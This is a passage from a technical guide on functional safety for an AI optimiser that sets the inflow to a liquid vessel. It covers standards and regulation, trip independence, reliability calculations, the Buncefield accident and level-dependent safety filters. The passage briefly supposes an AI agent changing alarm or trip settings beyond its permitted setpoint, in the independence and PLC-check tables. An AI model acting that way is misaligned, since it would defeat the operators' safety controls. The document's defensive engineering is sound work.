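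TR 5469 suggests checking the data against the plant's hazard analysis. For the blocked filter, developers would confirm that the data includes such events, then check for enough examples of each reasonable variation, such as sudden and partial blockages at different levels. They would also test whether similar inputs produce similar results. A model that sends 0.6 at a level of 3.10 m and 1.2 at 3.11 m, with everything else unchanged, fails this test.

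These checks are sensible, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough. TR 5469 bases the amount of test data on the required risk reduction and the complexity of the operating conditions, but gives no figure. It also acknowledges that well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

An annex to TR 5469 assesses how each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI. Most can be applied to the code around the model. Coding rules suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is feasible for parts of a system but hardly feasible for all of it. The annex lists one technique, software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, as inappropriate for AI.

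### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 is based on a view of AI that does not fit adaptive controllers, which adjust their own behaviour while they run. His examples come from NASA. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost its normal flight controls, and its crew had to steer with the engines. NASA later modified an MD-11 so that a neural network translated the pilot's usual movements into changes in engine thrust. By Ladkin's account, engineers trained the network beforehand, and it continued to adapt in flight.

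The passage Ladkin quotes from TR 5469 divides AI into a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. He compares such a model to an oracle that answers questions. The algorithm resembles a software library, so developers can often handle it with existing safety methods. An adaptive controller has a different structure, because the network is itself the controller and its output is a command to the actuators. If that command is wrong, the aircraft does the wrong thing. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

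The published text of TR 5469 weakens part of Ladkin's objection because it differs from the passage he quotes. It describes a model and its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The vessel's optimiser fits that description, since the layout of its network is the model and the learned numbers are the parameters. TR 5469 applies existing methods to the layout and calls complex learned parameters a major challenge, so it places the difficulty in the learned part of the controller, as Ladkin does. Ladkin also concedes that a prediction is only one example of an output, so a setpoint or a valve command could be another.

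Other parts of the published text support his conclusion. TR 5469's diagram of an AI system leaves out feedback loops, as stated in a note beneath it, yet feedback is what makes control difficult. Each setpoint that the optimiser sends changes the level it reads a minute later, so a model with small errors on recorded data can still drive the plant into conditions that the data doesn't cover. A network that adapts while flying an aircraft also fails the condition that learning happen only offline, and it would be hard to argue that such a network has no effect on safety. TR 5469 therefore offers no usable route for controllers that learn in operation. A supervisory optimiser with fixed parameters fits the scheme better, provided that engineers also test it in a closed loop.

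Ladkin proposes judging a model by whether its subject has definite answers, whether the model's answers are accurate, and whether people can trace the reasoning behind them. He says an adaptive controller needs to be accurate on all inputs within its operating range. For the vessel, that range would have to include the blocked filter.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* covers requirements, and the committee registered the project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples of application. It is a committee draft, a stage at which national bodies are still proposing changes,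 and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The specification's scope is similar to that of TR 5469. According to BSI, it applies to all types of AI, with particular detail on machine learning, and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Its treatment of conventional safety functions around an AI system will probably matter most to process plants, because the vessel uses this arrangement. Until the specification is published, a plant owner can follow TR 5469 but has no international AI safety specification that it can require a supplier to meet.

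### How nuclear regulators approach it

In 2024, without waiting for the standards, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They start from existing nuclear safety practice and vary the scrutiny according to how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed.

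TR 5469 accounts for consequence separately from usage level. An optimiser for a vessel of drinking water would have the same usage level as one for a vessel of acid, and the SIL of the trip would reflect the difference in consequence. The nuclear approach considers consequence from the start, which is useful for an optimiser that has no SIL of its own. Like TR 5469, the nuclear paper is guidance and does not license any particular system.

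### The joint guidance from CISA and eight other agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers security as well as safety and is written more for plant owners than for designers. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology (OT), establish governance and assurance, and build oversight and failsafe practices into the systems.

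For the vessel, an owner following the guidance would first ask whether an established method, such as an ordinary level controller, already does the job. If AI still looked worthwhile, the contract should require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, and should give the operator control over disabling AI features. The owner would set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and would add the optimiser's possible failures, and the ways to bypass or replace it, to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

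CISA and its partners state that their guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing legal duty. An owner who connects an untested optimiser to a valve therefore breaks no rule in the guidance, but may breach other obligations.

The guidance warns most firmly against letting language models make safety decisions. It uses "safety" only for physical, functional safety, so the warning clearly covers a language model that decides whether to trip the vessel, but not one that suggests a maintenance date. The optimiser's setpoints are a less clear case because they are production decisions that can create a hazard. CISA's advice to limit active control without a human in the loop does not rule them out.

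CISA also says that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that standards for OT are lacking. The leading standards it lists are three security documents from ETSI, a European standards body. TR 5469 had been available for almost two years by then, but it does not contradict CISA's statement because it is a technical report, not a full standard. CISA adds that AI systems may fail to meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that nobody has yet established whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

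Definitions of AI vary enough to cause trouble in contracts. CISA's guidance describes AI broadly, including conventional PLC routines and some safety instrumented systems, although it concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents. Under that description, a clause that banned "AI" from safety functions could ban the ordinary trip at 3.8 m.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a narrower definition of AI, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore covers the trained optimiser but not the vessel's conventional trip.

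The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The vessel's optimiser could qualify if the vessel were in a waterworks. In a chemical plant, that entry would not apply, even though an overflow there might do more harm. The optimiser could then be high-risk only under another part of the Act.

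It is less clear whether the optimiser is a safety component. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines the term to include any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An optimiser that can overfill a vessel seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's introductory recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but that it can function without, such as water-pressure monitoring. The optimiser does not fit that description, because its purpose is to run the plant. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so an owner would be unwise to rely on this one alone. The owner might also argue that a failure endangers nobody while an independent trip backs up the optimiser, but that argument depends on the trip being reliable.

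The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, enable logging and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate and robust. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which fits established practice in process plants. If a system continues to learn, its provider must address the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and distort later behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

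These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and deferred them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. A waterworks that installs the optimiser in late 2026 has more than a year before the high-risk duties begin, but its ordinary obligations to run a safe plant still apply during that time.

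### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers machines that manufacturers place on the EU market and substantial modifications to machines already in use. The vessel by itself is probably not a machine, but the motor-driven pump downstream is.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to involve an independent body, rather than rely on their own assessment, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The same rule covers machinery with such systems built in. A learned model that decided when to stop the pump to protect a nearby worker could fall under this rule. A model that only chose the most efficient pump speed normally would not, because it performs no safety function.

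The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that continues to learn after delivery. It is less clear whether it covers a model that was trained before delivery and then fixed, since that model's behaviour evolved only during training. A manufacturer planning a safety function that uses a fixed machine-learning model would do well to settle this with an assessment body early.

Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and each record must be kept for a year. For the pump, the defined task might be a range of speeds and pressures. A manufacturer could hardly show from training results alone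 that a learned controller will never leave that range, so conventional limits outside the model are the more practical way to comply.

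## Safety systems that work independently of the AI

The most widely accepted way to run a plant with an AI optimiser is to assume that the optimiser will sometimes be wrong and to fit a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) that stops the process when it is. The safety case then depends mainly on equipment that engineers already know how to verify.

On the vessel, the trip at 3.8 m does this with its own sensor, safety controller and spring-closed valve, which sits upstream of the control valve. Under the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the process should normally stay in its safe state after a trip until it is reset. Otherwise the valve could reopen at 3.79 m and the optimiser would resume filling. For the same reason, a person, not the optimiser, should do the reset. The standard also calls for a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety controller.

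### What independence requires

A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) is useful only if the fault that causes overfilling cannot also disable the trip. Engineers therefore look for everything the SIS shares with the control system.

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both systems | Arrangement on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | It reads low, so the optimiser overfills the vessel and the trip's reading never reaches 3.8 m | The SIS has its own sensor with its own connection to the vessel |
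| Controller | A crash stops normal control and the trip together | A separate safety controller runs the trip |
| Valve | The control valve sticks open and cannot obey the trip | A separate spring-closed valve shuts the inlet |
| Network | Heavy traffic from the optimiser delays the trip signal | The trip signal has its own wires |
| Power | A surge damages both controllers | Each has its own supply, and losing the SIS supply shuts the valve |
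| Write access | The optimiser, or an intruder using its account, changes the trip level from 3.8 m to 4.8 m | The SIS sends readings out but accepts no settings or commands from the optimiser |

The IEC standard is less strict than this table. It allows the two systems to exchange operating information as long as this doesn't compromise the trip. It also allows them to share a device whose failure would both cause a demand and disable the trip, but only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Owners most often consider sharing sensors and valves.

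When a system includes AI, write access deserves the most attention. The standard defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of an ordinary function nor programming access to it can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. If a language-model agent could log in to a workstation from which engineers program both controllers, the vessel would fail this test even if every sensor, wire and valve were separate.

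### How reliable the trip has to be

The reliability that the trip needs follows from the usual multiplication across the layers, which engineers call layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA):

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Suppose the vessel also has an overflow line, a pipe at the 4.0 m mark that carries excess liquid to a catch tank. The analysts credit it with a PFD of 0.01, since it may be blocked when needed. The owner will tolerate at most 2×10⁻⁵ spills a year, or one in 50,000 years. That rate is too low to observe on one vessel, but across 1,000 similar vessels it means an average of one spill every 50 years.

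If the level reaches 3.8 m once in ten years, the calculation is:

0.1 × PFD of the SIS × 0.01 = 0.00002

The SIS needs a PFD of 0.02, which falls in SIL 1. The 0.1 has to cover every cause of overfilling, including a bad setpoint, a stuck control valve and a blocked outlet, because, according to Lundteigen, analysts add up the results for all initiating events before comparing the total with the target.

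If the optimiser runs the vessel closer to its ceiling and the level reaches 3.8 m once a year, the required PFD drops to 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. The SIS no longer meets the requirement, even though nothing in it has changed.

The difference affects the maintenance schedule. A trip that sits idle can fail without anyone noticing, so technicians test it at intervals. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate, the average PFD is roughly that rate multiplied by half the time between tests. For example, a single-channel SIS that develops such a fault once in 50 years (0.02 a year) has a PFD of 0.02 if it is tested every two years. Reducing the PFD to 0.002 by testing alone would require a test about every ten weeks. Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing doesn't make equipment more reliable and only compensates for its lack of reliability. SIL 2 also has stricter rules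 for hardware and working methods, so the owner might have to replace parts of the SIS anyway.

The low-demand method does not apply above one demand a year because it relies on tests to find most hidden faults before a demand does. If the level reaches 3.8 m every month, the next demand will usually arrive before the next test, so almost every dangerous fault in the SIS leads to an overflow. The spill frequency is then roughly the SIS's dangerous failure rate multiplied by 0.01 for the overflow line. To meet the target, the SIS may fail dangerously at most 0.002 times a year, or about 2.3×10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is SIL 2 in the high-demand column. The SIS in the example fails ten times as often, and no practical test schedule would fix this. Lundteigen counts exactly one demand a year as high demand, but the vessel needs SIL 2 at that rate by either measure.

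Having a SIS therefore does not justify taking less care with the AI. An owner who relies on the trip to catch the optimiser's mistakes uses up the risk reduction it was meant to provide.

IEC requires owners to record the demand rate they assumed and to check it against actual operation. This check is slow for a new optimiser. If demands arrive at random, a year without one shows only, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about three a year. Showing that it is no more than 0.1 a year would take about 30 years without a demand, with no change to the model in that time. Counting how often the level passes the 3.6 m ceiling would give an earlier warning.

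### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is valid only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several layers, and even a rare one can account for most of the combined probability of failure.

Suppose the optimiser and the SIS share a level transmitter that starts to read dangerously low once in 20 years. Each such fault causes the overfilling and also prevents the trip, so the PFD of the SIS for that event is 1, whatever SIL the safety controller is certified to. The spill frequency is 0.05 × 1 × 0.01, or 5×10⁻⁴ a year, 25 times the target.

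Fitting a second transmitter of the same model is of limited help because some faults affect both. If one in 20 of these faults does so, perhaps because the same deposit coats both transmitters, the result is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 2.5×10⁻⁵ a year, which alone exceeds the whole target. Transmitters that use different measuring principles, such as radar and pressure, are less likely to fail together, but they still can.

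IEC requires designers to assess the independence, diversity and physical separation of the layers, and gives the example of a material that plugs both a relief valve and the SIS's sensors. On the vessel, sludge could block the overflow line and the sensor connection at once. Ed Marszal, president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, says on its podcast that flow transmitters' separate connections to a pipe can plug at the same time because they carry the same fluid.

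An AI can also create a dependency between layers that look separate on a drawing. If an operator responds to the 3.6 m alarm by consulting an AI assistant that reads the same database as the optimiser, a frozen value in that database can cause errors in both systems. The analysts should then give the operator's response little or no credit.

### How much credit the control system can earn

IEC 61511 sets two limits on how much analysts may trust a basic process control system. Under the first, they may not assume that the system's dangerous failures place demands on a protection layer less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (about 0.09 a year, or once in 11 years) unless the system itself meets the standard. According to Kenexis, this limit remains in the current edition, and an owner who claims a lower rate is in effect treating the control loop as a SIL 1 safety controller.

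The rate of 0.1 demands a year in the vessel's calculation is therefore close to the lowest anyone may assume for ordinary control. It is not a default for an AI inside the control system, because the AI's errors are mostly systematic. If the downstream filter blocks four times a year and the optimiser mishandles it every time, that cause alone produces four demands a year, however reliable the computer is.

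The other limit is on how much risk reduction analysts can credit to the control system. The 2003 edition keeps it below a factor of ten, and the current one allows up to and including ten. If the control system itself caused the event, Lundteigen's method gives it no credit. The current edition is slightly more generous and, as Kenexis explains, lets analysts credit one further layer within the control system. If something else caused the event, they may credit two. Each layer must be sufficiently independent of the cause and of the other layer.

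Suppose the vessel's control system has an alarm at 3.6 m and an interlock that cuts the inflow at 3.7 m. If the optimiser's setpoint caused the overfilling, the analysts may count the alarm or the interlock, but not both. If the vessel overfilled because a downstream pump outside the control system stopped, they may count both, for a combined factor of 100. Marszal's rule of thumb is that such layers may share only the control system's central processor, so each needs its own sensor, input card, output card and final device. By his calculations, two layers that share only the processor can together achieve a factor of 100, but no arrangement with a shared processor can achieve 1,000.

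A backup controller does not change this. Marszal says that distributed control systems run in "hot standby", where the backup takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed. If the fault goes undetected, the faulty controller stays in charge. A bad setpoint is even harder to catch, because the controller carrying it out has no fault to detect.

The 3.7 m interlock could still be worth having. With full credit, it would reduce demands on the SIS from one a year to 0.1 a year, and the required PFD would return to 0.02. To qualify for that credit, it would need a level sensor that the optimiser doesn't use and settings that the optimiser can't change. A safety filter that checks setpoints against the optimiser's own level reading would not qualify, although it may still prevent many demands.

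### Whether the trip acts in time

A trip can work perfectly and still be too late. Engineers call the time between a control failure and the accident, if no safety function acts, the process safety time. If the vessel stands at 3.1 m when a bad setpoint produces a net inflow of 10 litres a second, it overflows after 180 seconds. The level takes 140 of those seconds to reach the trip, which leaves 40 seconds for the SIS:

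(4.0 − 3.8) m × 2 m² = 0.4 m³ = 400 litres

400 litres ÷ 10 litres a second = 40 seconds

Suppose the sensor takes 2 seconds to register the level, the safety controller 1 second to respond and the valve 15 seconds to close. The total is 18 seconds, which leaves 22 seconds to spare. Even if the full flow continued until the valve had shut, the level would stop at 3.89 m.

At this flow, the level rises from the 3.6 m alarm to the trip in 40 seconds, so the operator has very little time to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act. An analyst who credited the alarm when the level rose slowly should reconsider that credit if the optimiser can raise it this fast.

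The calculation has to use the largest flow the equipment can pass, because the optimiser may command it. If the inlet can pass 30 litres a second and the outlet is blocked, there are only 13 seconds between the trip and the overflow. Flow falls as a valve closes, but some valves pass most of it until they are nearly shut, so a cautious designer would assume full flow until the valve is shut. Restricting the inlet pipe to 20 litres a second would allow 20 seconds. Lowering the trip level would also allow more time, but would probably cause more trips.

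IEC requires the safety specification to include the response time. If a continuously acting safety function depends on equipment with no duplicate, IEC also requires the plant to detect a dangerous fault and act on it before an accident can develop. Valves slow down as they age, so a proof test should measure how long the valve takes to close as well as whether it closes.

### Buncefield

Like the vessel, the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a gauge for normal filling and an independent switch to stop an overfill. Both failed on 11 December 2005. No AI was involved, but the accident is the best-documented case of a plant left unprotected despite having two separate safety layers. This account follows *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators responsible for major-hazard sites).

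Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, had been filling with petrol since the previous evening. At 03:05 its gauge stuck and the level display stopped rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same reading, so none sounded. Control room operators relied largely on those alarms, and nobody noticed that the gauge had stuck.

The independent switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It had a lever for periodic testing, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The supplier had not explained this to the installer or the depot. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the switch did not work.

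Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour spread to a diameter of about 360 metres and exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

There had been plenty of time to act, but the level display was frozen and supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour, which would cut the time to fill any remaining space by almost two fifths. The emergency stop button on their screen had also never been connected.

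The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Not every occurrence would have led to an overfill, but any analysis that assumed one ordinary control failure every 11 years no longer matched conditions at the depot. Supervisors often cleared the fault by raising the gauge and letting it settle, and many of the faults were never recorded in the defect log. The depot depended more on the switch as the gauge became less reliable, but the switch was often inoperable, which left only the gauge. The Competent Authority found that management had not examined the two together.

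The gauge and the switch were different devices with different faults, so a wiring diagram would have shown two independent layers, but poor maintenance and fault reporting weakened both. An owner who installs an optimiser could repeat this mistake by dismissing each trip as a nuisance that the SIS has dealt with. Supervisors at the depot also sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm, because storage space was short. An optimiser trained on those records could learn to do the same.

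After the accident, regulators, industry and trade unions agreed on tighter rules through the Process Safety Leadership Group. The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* recommends that depots fit automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. The receiving site must also be able to stop a transfer without relying on a remote party or a communications link. Applied to the vessel, this requirement rules out any trip that depends on a response from an optimiser in a supplier's cloud.

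PSLG also warns that simple on-off switches can sit inactive for long periods with hidden faults, so sites must test them periodically. Buncefield adds that someone must confirm after the test that the device is back in service. A transmitter that measures the level continuously has an advantage because engineers can compare its reading with that of the control system's sensor every day and notice when either reading stops changing.

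### Whether AI can work inside the safety system

Everything so far has kept the AI outside the SIS. Specialists disagree about whether it must always stay there.

Current rules mostly oppose using AI in safety systems. Kenexis' *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming* quotes a condition in IEC 61511 that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration", which applies to general-purpose controllers that a plant configures for safety use. The consultancy traces similar exclusions back to a 1996 American standard and attributes them to the difficulty of verifying a trained model. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, also finds that IEC 61508 does not suit algorithms as complex as those of machine learning.

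On the other side, Kenexis argues that conventional sensors cannot detect some hazards, and gives the example of a vehicle that must recognise a person in the road from camera images. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) is also favourable, and argues that European AI law could allow AI into critical infrastructure from which safety standards had excluded it, with benefits for clean energy and cities. Those benefits are a reason to want such systems, but they don't show that the systems would be safe enough.

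The argument from sensing is the strongest, but it hardly applies to the vessel, because an ordinary sensor can measure 3.8 m directly. It applies better to leaks. At Buncefield, cameras recorded white vapour around the tank soon after the overflow began, and a model that recognised it might have raised the alarm well before 06:01. But flammable-gas detectors could have served much the same purpose, and PSLG's recommendations include both gas detection and cameras that alert operators to changes.

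A model could also be used for diagnostics, which TR 5469 places at a lower usage level than automatic trip decisions. It could monitor the SIS's level sensor and valve for signs of wear or sticking that a fixed rule would miss. It should be able to request an inspection, or perhaps a shutdown, but never to delay or cancel a trip. If it misses a fault, the plant is then no worse off than it would be without the model, as long as nobody relaxes the other checks. False alarms are still a problem because they stop production and teach people to ignore the warnings.

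Many faults can be detected without AI. If the flow meters show 0.2 m³ a minute more entering the vessel than leaving, the level should rise by 0.1 m a minute, and a short conventional program can raise an alarm if it doesn't. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the Buncefield gauge could warn of this kind of mismatch.

Whether the diagnostic model can run in the control system or must be part of the safety instrumented system (SIS) depends on what people do with its output. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, an alarm that prompts an operator to report a faulty part for repair may run in the control system, although it needs the same testing and change control as the SIS. If the operator must close a valve in response, the alarm counts as part of the SIS, and an AI model that produced it would have to meet the requirements for a safety function.

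Diagnostic models can drift too. A session announced by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, covered Lundteigen's views on using AI in safety instrumented systems and Niclas Flehmig's examples of why a trained system's performance may degrade in operation. There are few chances to notice this in a diagnostic model because the faults it looks for are rare.

That matters most if the owner uses the model to justify fewer tests. The SIS in the earlier calculation needed a test every ten weeks to reach a PFD of 0.002. If the model promptly found half of the hidden faults, the interval could double to about 20 weeks. If it found none of them, the longer interval would raise the PFD to 0.004 and the expected spill frequency to twice the target, and nothing on the operator's screen would show it. It is safer to use the model to prompt extra inspections and leave the test schedule unchanged.

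## Checking and limiting AI outputs before they reach equipment

Software between the optimiser and the valve should stop most bad setpoints before the trip has to act. Ordinary controller code can catch crude errors, but catching subtler ones requires a safety filter, which is conventional software that checks each AI output against the state of the plant and replaces any that isn't permitted with the nearest permitted one.

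### From the staging variable to the setpoint

Suppose the inflow setpoint is 14 litres a second and the AI optimiser sends a new setpoint of 15. The optimiser should write this value to a staging variable, a memory location that no control loop reads. The PLC program then tests the value and copies it to the real setpoint only if it passes.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list that automation engineers compiled for PLC programmers, recommends separate memory blocks for reads, for writes from outside devices and for validating those writes. Its examples concern operator screens and intruders, but an AI's outputs need the same treatment. The checks on the vessel might look like this.

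| Check | Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The message counter has gone up in the last 20 seconds | The optimiser has crashed and the value is an old one |
| Well formed | The whole message has arrived and contains a number in the expected format | The message is part old and part new, or a calculation failed |
| Writable | The message addresses the inflow setpoint and nothing else | An agent tries to move the alarm from 3.6 m to 4.6 m |
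| Range | The value is between 0 and 23 litres a second, about the most the outlet can pass | The optimiser sends 900 because it has switched to litres a minute |
| Rate of change | The value is at most 3 litres a second above the setpoint of ten seconds ago | The setpoint jumps from 14 to 23 |

The value of 15 passes all five.

Whether the checks work depends on small details of the code. A failed calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, testing whether it is larger or smaller than another value always gives false. A program that rejects values below 0 or above 23 would therefore let it through, while one that accepts only values from 0 to 23 would stop it. A faulty value can also be stored as a normal-looking one. If the PLC stores flows in hundredths in a 16-bit register, 670 litres a second can wrap round and appear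 as 14.64. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* includes a check for this kind of overflow.

When a value fails a check, the list allows the PLC to use either a default that does not harm the process or the last correct value. Either way, the PLC should record the failure or raise an alert. Neither option is automatically safe on the vessel. A default of zero inflow could run the downstream pump dry. The last correct value, 14, is safe only while enough liquid is leaving, so the PLC has to keep checking it against the level and, after a set time, hand control to another controller.

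Trimming a bad value to the nearest end of the range can be worse than rejecting it. The 900 in the table would become 23, the highest flow allowed, although the intended flow was 15. It is safer to reject values that make no sense and trim only those that are slightly too high.

### Why the checks belong in the PLC

These checks would be easier to write on the server that runs the optimiser, which has more computing power, but a crash or faulty update there could disable them along with the optimiser. Checks on the server would also cover only the server's own messages. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* makes this point about operator screens, whose built-in limits do not stop an intruder who sends forged messages directly to the PLC.

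The PLC also has the most recent process data. The vessel's PLC reads the level in every cycle, whereas the optimiser may use a reading that is a minute old. In that minute, a net inflow of 10 litres a second raises the level by 0.3 m. Fluchs (2021), in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, calls the PLC the best device for detecting that a variable is wrong, because its program contains the variable's context.

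Change control is another reason. According to the list, changes to operator-screen code usually get less rigorous review than changes to PLC code. Code on an AI server may well get even less, especially if a data team updates it every few weeks.

Fluchs, who co-led the project, points out that PLC code is poorly suited to authentication and encryption, so an intruder who sends a plausible value of 15 in the right format will pass every test in the table. Network controls have to guard against this. The project's members chose the 20 practices by vote, so the list is good evidence of what experienced engineers recommend, but not of how many incidents the practices prevent.

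An owner can check AI outputs both in the cloud, where the model runs, and in the local control system. DeepMind (2018) described an AI system for cooling data centres that first discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then compared the best remaining ones with a list of safety constraints from the operators. The system then sent its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints. The local check matters most when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong action, because that check does not use the model's confidence estimate.

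Process plants have a similar scheme called "verification of request", covered in recommendation NE 178 from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, NE 178 describes how outside systems can send recommendations back to a plant's core controls in a highly automated way without risking safety or availability.

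### What fixed limits miss

Range and rate limits don't account for how full the vessel is. If the downstream filter is blocked, as in the earlier example, a setpoint of 20 litres a second passes the range check but still overfills the vessel. The rate limit only delays this, since an optimiser that raises the setpoint by 3 litres a second every ten seconds takes it from 14 to 23 in half a minute.

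A fixed limit on inflow could prevent overflow by itself only if it never exceeded the lowest possible outflow. If engineers estimated that outflow at 5 litres a second, the vessel could never run at more than a quarter of its usual throughput. This restriction would be pointless most of the time, because a half-empty vessel has plenty of room. A better limit would allow more inflow when the level is low and less as it approaches the ceiling.

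### A limit that depends on the level

A discrete control barrier function is a mathematical way to set such a limit. Engineers choose a quantity h that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. For the vessel, h is the distance to the operating ceiling, 3.6 m minus the level. At every step, the controller may use only commands that satisfy

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

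where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. It is the largest share of the remaining distance that the level may use up in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper on motion planning, notes that smaller values keep a system further from the boundary. The filter then chooses the permitted command nearest to the AI's.

Suppose the steps last 10 seconds, γ is 0.1, and engineers assume that at least 5 litres a second always leaves the vessel. At a level of 3.4 m, the calculation is:

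h now = 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 m

smallest h allowed at the next step = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 m

largest rise in level = 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02 m

0.02 m × 2 m² = 0.04 m³ = 40 litres in 10 seconds, or 4 litres a second

largest inflow = 5 + 4 = 9 litres a second

The optimiser's setpoint of 15 is too high, so the filter sends 9. It would have passed a setpoint of 8 unchanged. For other levels the same steps give a short formula:

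largest inflow = 5 + 20 × h

This allows 15 litres a second at 3.1 m, 7 at 3.5 m and 5 at the ceiling.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves in a few lines that the rule works. If h starts at 0.2 m, it is at least 0.18 m after one step, at least 0.162 m after two, and at least 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ after k steps. This lower bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so the level can approach the ceiling but not cross it. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) uses the same rule inside a controller that plans several moves ahead.

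The proof assumes that a permitted command exists at every safe level and that the controller always uses one. This holds for the vessel as long as the valve can reduce the flow quickly enough, because shutting the inlet always satisfies the rule.

The proof also covers only the moments at which the PLC calculates. If the flows are steady between calculations, the vessel's level changes at a constant rate, so it cannot cross the ceiling and come back unnoticed, but a fast-changing pressure could exceed its limit and return within that time. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) bounds how much the plant can change during one interval, which gives a stricter condition that keeps the plant safe for the whole interval.

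### What the filter costs in throughput

The filter is cautious because it assumes minimum outflow. If the actual outflow is 20 litres a second, an inflow of 15 safely lowers the level, but at 3.4 m the filter cuts that inflow to 9. It allows an inflow of 20 only at 2.85 m or below, so the vessel can no longer hold its target level of 3.4 m at normal throughput.

Engineers can loosen the filter by raising γ. With γ at 0.5, the largest inflow allowed at 3.4 m is 25 litres a second. They can also replace the assumed outflow with the measured one, which allows 24 litres a second with γ still at 0.1. The filter then depends on the flow meter, and on the outflow not falling before the next step. If the outflow fell from 20 to 5 litres a second just after the calculation, the vessel would hold 150 litres more than planned by the next step, and its level would be 7.5 cm higher. Setting the filter's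 ceiling 7.5 cm lower would cover that case, and would probably reduce production much less than always assuming the worst outflow.

### If the outflow stops completely

The original filter is safe for a vessel that always loses at least 5 litres a second. If someone closes the outlet valve and the optimiser keeps sending a setpoint of 15 litres a second, the formula still permits an inflow of 5 when the level reaches the 3.6 m ceiling, with no outflow. This breaks one of the four constraints from the hazard analysis, which forbids a setpoint above the outflow at or above 3.6 m. If the program keeps using the same formula as the level rises further, h becomes negative and the permitted inflow falls, but it does not reach zero until 3.85 m, which is above the trip.

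The filter still helps, because the level takes about three and a half minutes to get from 3.4 m to the trip, compared with 53 seconds at an unfiltered 15 litres a second. But the filter's mathematical guarantee does not cover the current vessel, which differs from the one the guarantee applied to.

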